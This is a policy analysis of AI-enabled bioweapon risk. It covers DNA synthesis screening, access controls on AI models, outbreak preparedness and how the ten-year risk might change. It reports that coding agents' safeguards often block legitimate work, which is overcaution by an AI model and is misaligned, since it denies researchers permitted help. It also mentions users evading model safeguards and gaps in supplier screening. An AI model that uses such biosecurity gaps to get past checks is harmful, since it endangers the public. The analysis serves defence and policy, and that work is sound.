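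Part of the case for using several layers of defence is that together they stop more attacks than any one of them would. If controls on models, checks on materials and early detection each stopped 30 per cent of the attacks that reached them, a figure invented for illustration, about 34 per cent of attacks would get past all three. Righetti's figure for annual risk with advanced AI help would fall from 1.05 to 0.36 per cent, and the ten-year risk from 10 to 3.5 per cent. Attackers who used open models would avoid the controls on models and face only the other two layers. If all attackers did this, the ten-year risk would be 5.0 per cent. These calculations also assume that the layers are independent, but like the stages of an attack, they are not really so.

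### Access to model help

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, filter answers and reserve sensitive functions for verified scientists. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) says that Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. Guerra calls this approach managed access, and RAND cites similar controls on human genome data as a precedent.

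There is good evidence that such controls block questions, but little evidence that they prevent attacks. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that a developer can notice suspicious use of its own service, but not whether any of these users could have made a weapon or how many others went unnoticed.

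None of this applies to somebody running an open model at home. Researchers are working on safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra is unsure whether they will ever succeed.

Controls on biological data could be more durable. Guerra told Axios that companies already keep much of their data private and that she worries more about open data and tools, including those from universities. She would let only legitimate scientists use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. This restriction would limit future open models as well as closed ones, because developers cannot train on data they cannot obtain, but it would not affect data that people have already copied. It could also slow research, as Owens points out.

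### Checking orders for DNA

Someone with good advice from an open model still needs materials. A DNA synthesis company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used AI, which is why screening orders matters so much when model weights are public.

To screen an order, the company compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. It also checks that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a plausible reason for the order. The company may keep records so that investigators can trace material to its source.

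In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the think tank Institute for Progress, staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio argue for screening synthetic DNA orders. They and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. They argue that nearly every way of engineering a pandemic agent requires synthetic DNA, and that an order for it reveals far more about a buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. Sentinel Bio has a stake in this conclusion because it funds screening tools, but its staff acknowledge that collections of live pathogens are a comparably important point to secure and that DNA screening does not cover them.

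There is no direct evidence that screening stops attackers, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Researchers can test suppliers by posing as customers, and a 2025 study that did this suggested that many shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, though IFP cites several unpublished studies that also found screening inadequate. Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody questioned them.

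Cost is a poor excuse for these failures. Free software can check sequences against known dangers. Checking customers takes more work, but in one recent study AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. But a company that screens pays the whole cost of protecting everyone else, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less.

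Screening software also has technical limits. Researchers found that it missed some AI-redesigned sequences, and developers then patched it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences could fall behind as it becomes easier to design new organisms. IFP considers this less urgent than the problem of companies that do not screen at all. That seems right for now, but the priorities could reverse over ten years.

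### How many companies have to screen?

IFP argues that screening by other suppliers is still useful when one supplier is careless, because an attacker may not know which supplier is careless, and a refused order can lead to a police investigation. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police to trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one.

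The comparison with car transmitters makes DNA screening look more effective than it is. Car thieves steal repeatedly, and if 2 per cent of cars have transmitters, somebody who steals 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one that does. A person planning a biological attack may place only a few orders, so a much larger share of suppliers would have to screen to have a similar chance of catching them.

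IFP's target is for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen. The target is based partly on an unpublished model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, in which an attacker chooses a supplier, may get caught, and may try again. In the model, screening had almost no benefit when only a minority of suppliers did it, but the benefit rose quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent did.

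A much simpler calculation gives a similar pattern. It assumes that attackers pick suppliers at random, that companies that screen orders catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, and that half of all refusals end the attempt because the attacker is arrested or discouraged. After the other refusals, the attacker tries again.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attackers who eventually obtain the DNA |
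|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Refusals alone would achieve little here, because a persistent attacker who could keep trying after each one would eventually get through, even if every company screened. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore as important as refusing them. The figures also assume that attackers cannot tell which companies screen, and IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. That advice conflicts with certification schemes, which work only if honest customers know which suppliers qualify.

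The table also allows a rough estimate of screening's effect on annual risk. Suppose half of suppliers screen today, better law raises this to 80 per cent, and four-fifths of attackers need synthetic DNA. The number of attackers who get what they need would then fall by about 28 per cent. Righetti's estimate of the annual risk with advanced AI help would drop from 1.05 to about 0.75 per cent, and the ten-year risk from 10 to 7 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that screening could be well worth having and still leave most of the risk.

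### The open letter and the law

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, to check sequences and customers before shipping and to keep records of orders. The signatories of the open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The signatories urge Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

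The signatories call the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely mixed" and say the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. They ask for no new limits on AI models, so the AI companies among them are mostly calling for regulation of another industry. But leaders of that industry also signed, including the chief executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. A legal duty to screen would suit companies that already do so, since their cheaper rivals would have to screen too.

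On 5 November, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the previous framework, from 2024, let suppliers vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

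Private laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy unless they take federal money. This is a serious gap for this risk, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. The rules will help against such a person mainly if suppliers decide it is simpler to screen every customer, which NTI notes they don't have to do. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

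*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several American scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought its minimum length left a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy does not apply outside the United States.

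Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. The new policy requires such a machine to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall objects that the requirement applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not compel them to. Few machines are in use so far, according to IFP, and building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands later. An unprotected machine can stay in use for years, as a published model can, but it eventually wears out and nobody can copy it for free.

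Bills before Congress could close the gap for private buyers. One that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require sellers to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless material, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. In mid-November, NTI was urging lawmakers to combine the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, so a law covering the whole American market was still at least months away.

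The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require screening, and Britain named mandatory screening a priority in 2025, but IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had yet to put such mandates into effect. A British cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. That ratio depends on how likely a pandemic is, which nobody knows.

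About 25 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11 per cent in the EU and 33 per cent in China. American and European laws together would cover just over a third of these companies. Adding China would raise the share to 69 per cent, which is still below IFP's target unless companies elsewhere screen voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that improved its screening for this reason after the 2024 framework. This is only one example, and suppliers without American customers would not have the same incentive.

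### Spotting an attempt before release

A question to a chatbot, an order for DNA and a purchase of equipment may each look innocent. RAND wants companies and governments to share warning signs so that somebody can see them together.

Combining an AI service's monitoring records with those of DNA suppliers helps by reducing false alarms. Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, one of whom is preparing an attack. If its monitoring wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000, about a thousand innocent people come under suspicion. If one in a thousand of them also set off an alarm at a DNA supplier, combining the two records would leave about one innocent person to investigate. In practice it would leave more, because working virologists are likely to set off both alarms.

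Someone who uses an open model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company, so the combined search must rely on orders, payments and tips from acquaintances. An attacker who needs few purchases and tells nobody would be hard to find by any of these methods.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis. These records could help a supplier see how a customer arrived at a design, but they would be less reliable for work done with open tools because users of those tools control their own logs.

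Sharing information takes institutions as well as software. RAND says no single company, agency or country can build the necessary system, and that several of its nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts by itself. Under the November policy, screening systems will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which is a start on one part of the system RAND describes.

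### Limiting the deaths from an outbreak

Vaccines, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection by sequencing act mainly after a release. They reduce deaths per epidemic more than the number of epidemics, so the ten-year risk understates their value. They work equally well whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or no model.

Sequencing means reading the genetic material in a sample, for example from patients or wastewater. It can reveal an unfamiliar pathogen that tests for known diseases would miss. Early detection matters because infections multiply. If they double every five days, an alarm raised 30 days earlier comes when there are only a sixty-fourth as many. The number of lives saved depends on the response, and if officials ignore the warning for a month, they lose the time it gained. The Belfer Center considers American outbreak detection too reactive.

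Vaccines can greatly reduce deaths but usually have to match the pathogen, and they take time to develop, make and deliver. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A deliberate epidemic could be over in many places before a vaccine reached them.

Respirators and cleaner air (through ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light) reduce the spread of any pathogen that travels through the air, and governments can stockpile or install them in advance. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, if each infected person infects 2.5 others at the start, about 89 per cent of people eventually catch the disease. Cutting transmission by 40 per cent lowers that to about 58 per cent. A cut of more than 60 per cent would stop the epidemic from taking off, so these measures would then reduce the number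 of epidemics as well as their size. Achieving a cut that large across a whole country would be very hard, because people also infect one another at home and few wear respirators all day.

Owens emphasises that RAND also treats preparedness as a deterrent. Attackers have less reason to start an outbreak if they expect it to die out quickly, and fear of being identified gives governments a further reason to hold back. The threat of identification would probably do little to deter a lone attacker who expects to die.

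War on the Rocks argues that the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses is the main defence against AI-related biological risk, because current tools can modify existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. Gronvall similarly wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. The strongest practical argument for spending on pandemic response is that it would save lives in natural pandemics even if the forecasts of AI-assisted attacks turned out to be far too high.

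### What the experts expected safeguards to achieve

FRI also asked its 2025 panel how far safeguards would lower the 1.25 per cent annual risk in its influenza scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the panel's forecast fell to 0.4 per cent with two groups of safeguards in place, close to the baseline of 0.3 per cent. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added and about two-thirds of the total.

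One group of safeguards was a legal requirement in major economies for DNA companies to screen orders and customers. The other combined protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) with a requirement that frontier models stay closed. The key findings of the FRI memo mention only the jailbreaking protection, which makes the 0.4 per cent figure seem easier to reach than it is. Developers cannot reach that figure by improving their own filters while others publish the weights of equally capable models.

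By late 2026 the world had neither comprehensive screening laws nor a ban on open frontier models. The effect of screening alone depends on how much of the benefit comes from each of the two groups of defences. If each group would by itself remove the same share of the added risk, and the two worked independently, screening alone would lower the annual risk to about 0.6 per cent, or about 6 per cent over ten years. The equal split is only an illustration, and the 0.4 per cent is itself a judgement about laws and safeguards that nobody had yet tried.

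Delaying defences raises the ten-year risk considerably. If defences hold the annual risk at 0.4 per cent from the first year, the ten-year risk is 3.9 per cent. If the annual risk is 1.5 per cent (the panel's highest median) for the first three years and 0.4 per cent for the other seven, the ten-year risk is 7.1 per cent, and the three unprotected years contribute more of it than the seven protected ones. If the annual risk in those three years is 1.25 per cent, the experts' figure for the influenza scenario, the ten-year risk is 6.4 per cent.

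### Can defences arrive in time?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that trying to stop a capability from ever spreading is unrealistic, because it keeps getting cheaper to build a model of any given strength. She also argues that the attempt would require heavy-handed controls. But a dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and thinks society should use it to prepare.

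The obvious objection for biology is that the buffer is too short. Open models trail closed ones by a few months to a year. The American government ordered a revision of its screening framework in May 2025, published the new policy 18 months later and expects it to take full effect in October 2027. That is 29 months for one of the simpler defences, which will cover only part of the market in one country. RAND expects some of its measures to take years to build, and IFP says the same of vaccines and protective equipment.

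The objection is right about measures that have to start from scratch. It is weaker for measures that are nearly ready, such as a bill that Congress has already drafted or a screening tool that a supplier only has to switch on. The useful buffer may also last longer than the gap between models, though nobody knows by how much, because somebody with the intent, patience and laboratory skill to misuse a published model still has to get hold of it.

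Toner's argument works better for biology if preparation begins before the capability appears, as RAND also advises. Governments have reason to prepare early even when they are unsure that the danger will arrive, because much of the work would also help against natural pandemics and attackers who use no AI. Since the risk accumulates year by year, defences that arrive after the buffer ends still have value. If the annual risk stayed at 1.5 per cent for five years and then fell to 0.4 per cent, the ten-year risk would be 9.1 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent if it never fell.

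## Does the risk grow, stay level or fade over a decade?

Over ten years, defences could lower the annual risk, while better use of AI models, cheaper laboratory work and new biological tools could raise it. People who expect the danger to stop growing sometimes say it will saturate. They may mean that the annual risk will stop rising, or that it will fall so quickly that the cumulative risk approaches a ceiling however many years pass.

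Even if the annual risk levels off, the cumulative risk keeps growing. At a steady 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one epidemic is 14 per cent after ten years, 26 per cent after twenty and 36 per cent after thirty.

A falling annual risk limits the total only if it falls fast enough. If the risk drops by the same percentage every year, the annual risks add up to a finite sum however far ahead one counts. But if the risk is 1.5 per cent in the first year, half that figure in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly, from 4.4 per cent after ten years to 7.8 per cent after a hundred.

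Cumulative risk also has no ceiling if the annual risk falls but settles above zero. This is likely in biology, because a trained biologist could attempt an attack without AI. The cumulative risk that AI adds could therefore level off while the overall risk of a human-caused epidemic kept rising.

### Two paths with similar totals

A ten-year total can reveal little about future risk, because rising and falling risks can produce similar totals. In one hypothetical case, the annual risk starts at 0.3 per cent and grows by 20 per cent a year. In another, it starts at 1.5 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year.

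| | Growing path | Falling path |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk in year 1 | 0.30% | 1.50% |
| Annual risk in year 5 | 0.62% | 0.61% |
| Annual risk in year 10 | 1.55% | 0.20% |
| Ten-year risk | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk over the following ten years | 39% | 0.7% |
| Total risk over all future years | No ceiling below 100% | Never above 7.3% |

The starting figures match the baseline and the highest median from FRI's 2025 survey, but the 20 per cent growth rate is only an illustration. For comparison, Righetti's estimate for today would have to grow by about 24 per cent a year to reach his estimate for advanced AI help in year ten. The growing path would pass 100 per cent in year 33, so its growth would have to slow before then.

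Whether annual risk grows or falls also affects when defences are most useful. A measure that halves the annual risk from the sixth year onwards removes about 36 per cent of the ten-year total on the growing path, but only 12 per cent on the falling one.

### What could raise the risk if models stopped improving

Even if nobody released a more capable model after the first year, the annual risk could still rise as people learned to get more out of the models they had. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices in their study used poor strategies, since the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the molecular biology test, better use of the same models could have nearly doubled the novices' scores.

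Hong and colleagues suggest that participants in the Active Site trial may also have had trouble using the models to their full ability, and that novices who were better at using them could achieve more. Their other explanation is that written tests overstate how useful models are to untrained people. A trial that gave one model to both practised and unpractised users would help to tell these explanations apart. Practice alone may not be enough, since the Active Site participants came to see the models as less helpful over the eight weeks.

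Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with software tools, could make an unchanged model more useful. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested 15 models on using specialised biological software for a sensitive protein-design problem. They gave each model ten attempts at a planning task and at each of eight further steps. Seven closed models refused every task. Only Gemini 3 Pro completed each of the eight steps at least once, but it succeeded in just three of ten attempts at each of the two steps that relied most on biological judgement. Multiplying its success rates across the eight steps gives a less than 3 per cent chance of completing all eight in one run.

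The open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly partly because they often stopped before using any tools. On the step that involved operating a design tool, they averaged 0.48 and 0.29 out of 1, but 0.96 and 0.97 in the runs where they didn't stop early. Eleven human experts averaged 0.86. The high scores seem to come from only five and three runs respectively, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that better software around an open model could improve its results without changing the model. Such software would not have helped with design strategy, where all four open-weight models scored zero.

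Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (NTI, 2026) reports that coding agents already make biological software easier to use than the specialised scientific agents of mid-2025 did. The experts she interviewed also said that the coding agents' safeguards, which do not apply to open models, often block legitimate work.

Cheaper computing would let more people run large open models, and for longer. Faster software has the same effect. RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein design tool released in December 2025, is about ten times as fast as its predecessor. But extra runs help only people who can tell good results from bad ones, which novices do poorly.

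Falling laboratory costs would let more people try. If every biologist with a doctorate could buy the equipment, instead of the 60 per cent Righetti assumes, his central estimate of today's annual risk would rise from 0.15 to about 0.23 per cent. Doubling the 200 million people in his least trained group would add only 0.005 percentage points today, because almost all of them would fail, but about 0.2 points with advanced AI help. Cheaper equipment therefore adds more risk when models are more capable.

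It is uncertain how fast laboratory work will become cheaper or easier. Teran's experts said that cloud laboratories could automate particular procedures but could not handle the variety of a human researcher's work. But within two to five years, they expect systems that continuously design molecules, test them and retrain on the results. Teran warns that such systems could improve rapidly and might remove the need for laboratory expertise. That would make the annual risk grow faster later in the decade, but this is a forecast about systems that do not yet work this way.

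Biological knowledge also builds up whether or not AI improves. A model with web access can read papers published after its training ended, so the knowledge available to it can grow even if its capability stays fixed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* also points out that nobody can withdraw high-risk data once it is on the open web.

### What biological design tools can do

Some of this published knowledge becomes training data for biological design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, so the yearly rate roughly doubled.

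*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises figures from that year's International AI Safety Report, which rated 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open. Only 3 per cent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards against misuse.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a genome model called Evo to write complete genomes for new versions of a virus that infects only the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time*, Evo produced around 700,000 candidates. The researchers tested 285, and 16 worked. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus.

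Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses were still more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones. Scientists had also studied the original virus for nearly a century, and no one knows whether the method would work for other families of viruses. Teran describes progress in other design tools as steady and incremental. Protein models can now design molecules that bind to a target about as tightly as antibody drugs do, but biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and at handling cases unlike their training data.

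Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows how quickly early signs of an ability to design viruses would turn into full ability. It might take six months, a year or much longer. Forecasts that extend recent progress smoothly over ten years therefore have little support.

### More severe attacks, or more attackers?

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two effects. AI can lower the barriers to using existing biological capabilities, so more people have them. It can also raise the ceiling of harm by letting skilled people make something more dangerous than they could before.

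Design tools mainly do the latter. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that somebody still has to turn a digital design into physical material, assemble it and test it. A person who cannot make a known virus gains little from the design of a new one. Testing is a particular problem because nobody can check in advance how a new virus would spread among people, whereas the Stanford researchers could try hundreds of designs on bacteria.

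The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* similarly describes lower barriers as the most immediate danger and AI-assisted pathogen design as the most serious long-term one. Righetti's scenario in which AI also helps people find new viruses fits this view, since it raises expected deaths far more than annual risk.

The ten-year risk can therefore fail to reflect most of the effect of design tools. If the annual risk stays at 1.5 per cent and an epidemic kills one million people on average, expected deaths over the decade are 150,000. If that average starts at one million but grows by 10 per cent a year, expected deaths rise to about 240,000, while the ten-year risk remains 14 per cent.

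Agents make the two effects harder to tell apart. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the best closed model matched the human experts at operating a design tool, and several models wrote more complete plans than the experts did. If agents can run the software, more people will be able to produce a design on a computer, but the number who can make it in a laboratory will not necessarily grow as fast. An attack requires both steps.

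### Restricting the riskiest training data

Design tools learn from data, so withholding some data could slow their progress. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than their natural forms.

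Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, controls would become stricter at each level. At the lower restricted levels, providers would manage access and check users' identities. At the higher ones, researchers would need approval and would work in a secure computing environment, where they could analyse the data but not remove it. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as government grantees. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The proposal would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives.

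Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of a model's training weakens the related abilities. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. It regained some of this ability when researchers later trained it on the kind of data that had been left out. A developer who excludes data therefore achieves little if others can download the same data.

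Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to newly created data, so everything already public would remain available. The proposal could therefore slow growth in the risk but would do almost nothing to reduce its present level. It may still be useful, because the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological tools to keep needing large datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a chapter of that report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Future tools may therefore depend heavily on data that nobody has collected yet.

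The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to what it predicts or designs. If models could predict dangerous traits from ordinary genetic sequences, restricting the most sensitive data would leave much of the risk in place. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses thrive from sequences alone, and that their data levels would need revision if this approach worked widely. They also say the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

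The general aim has broader support than these particular rules. Bloomfield and colleagues say that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. NTI's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) separately proposes restricting access to the tools themselves, according to how risky each one is. The two approaches could work together, since people could otherwise get around tool restrictions by training their own tool on public data, or get around data restrictions by downloading a tool already trained on the data.

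Commercial secrecy may have a similar effect without any new rules. Teran reports that companies increasingly train their best biological models on private data and keep the models to themselves. This would slow the spread of advanced design ability to outsiders, but it also makes it harder for governments to see what the models can do.

### Has the advice reached its limit?

One argument that annual risk will stay level is that AI models already give good enough advice, so only physical barriers remain. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this some support. In 2024, a model outscored biology PhD holders on the institute's question set for the first time, and later models have far surpassed them. An attacker may gain little from further improvements to answers that are already better than an expert's.

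UK AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. Advice can also still improve in some respects, as the low scores for design strategy in the tests by Cai and colleagues show. In the Active Site trial, many novices failed because they had a bad plan, which better advice could have corrected.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute says novices can also succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But Hong and colleagues found a much smaller effect on laboratory work, so estimates of annual risk should not use the gain in written protocols without adjustment.

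A firm limit on the quality of AI advice would not immediately stop the risk from growing, because attackers could still learn to use the models better. Suppose that models can at most double an attacker's chance of success, and that 10 per cent of attackers know how to get this full benefit in the first year, rising by 10 percentage points a year until all of them do in the tenth. The others get no benefit. If the annual risk without AI is 0.15 per cent, the annual risk with AI rises from 0.165 to 0.30 per cent over the decade, although the models never improve. The ten-year risk is 2.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent if only 10 per cent of attackers ever learned. After that, the annual risk stays at 0.30 per cent and the cumulative risk keeps growing.

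### Will the supply of attackers run out?

Very few people want to start an epidemic, which keeps the annual risk low. This limits the total risk over a decade only if new people don't replace those who have tried and failed.

Suppose 20 people in the world are willing to try, a tenth of those who have not yet tried do so each year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If nobody joins the group, it makes about 13 attempts in ten years and 20 in all, so the total risk levels off at about 18 per cent. If new recruits keep the group at 20, there are two attempts every year. The risk is then about 18 per cent after ten years and 33 per cent after twenty, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

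The second version is much closer to reality. Each year people finish biology degrees, join extremist movements or go through personal crises, while others who were dangerous lose interest or die. Even a small group would eventually run out of attackers only if no one new joined it. Righetti implicitly assumes such turnover by applying his yearly attempt rates to whole populations. No study has measured how quickly new people replace those who leave, and the group could shrink if a violent ideology lost its appeal.

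Reports from AI companies do not yet help much with this question. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic linked the five cases it disclosed to research efforts associated with "state actors of concern", so they are poor evidence about how often new lone attackers appear.

### Can a quiet record show which way the risk is moving?

Years without an attack do little to distinguish a growing risk from a falling one. In the table above, the probability of ten years without an epidemic is 92.5 per cent on the growing path and 93.5 per cent on the falling path. Somebody who gave the two paths equal odds at the start would still give the growing path a 49.7 per cent probability after such a decade. Yet the annual risk in year eleven would be 1.9 per cent on the growing path and 0.16 per cent on the falling one.

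Forecasters can revise their estimates in response to better evidence than the absence of disaster, as they did when Parry and colleagues showed them the results of the Active Site trial. Repeating such trials would show which way the risk is moving long before the record of attacks could.

### If open models stop improving, and if they don't

If capability stayed fixed for a decade, annual risk would probably rise while users gained skill and developers built the most useful tools, then level off. For example, if annual risk followed the growing path for five years and then stayed at 0.62 per cent, the ten-year risk would be 5.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent if growth continued. Over the following decade, the risk would be about 6 per cent with the plateau and 39 per cent with continued growth.

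The best evidence about this case would come from holding the model constant, for example by repeating the Active Site trial with the same 2025 models but with practised users, a longer deadline or better agents. If success rates hardly changed, an early plateau would look likely. Researchers could also track laboratory prices and the number of people using cloud laboratories, because either could keep the risk rising after users had learned all they could.

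If open models keep improving throughout the decade, the risk has no natural plateau, and recent history fits this scenario better. Open models are less than a year behind closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so they will probably keep improving for as long as closed models do. How much the annual risk rises depends on whether better models lead to more success in the laboratory.

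Forecasters' median predictions for repeats of the Active Site trial in 2026 and 2030 imply that novices' success with AI will grow by about 12 per cent a year. If everyone without a biology doctorate improved at that rate for a decade and nothing else changed, the annual risk would rise from 0.15 per cent today, by Righetti's estimate, to about 0.22 per cent in year ten. The ten-year risk would be 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent if the annual risk stayed level. For the annual risk to grow by 20 per cent a year, there would have to be other changes, such as substantial AI help for trained biologists, more attempts, or faster progress among novices than forecasters expect.

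Opinion surveys are less useful for choosing between the two cases. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts think AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines experts who think the risk has already risen with those who expect it to rise soon. Laboratory trials of each new generation of open models, with both novices and trained biologists, would measure growth much more clearly.
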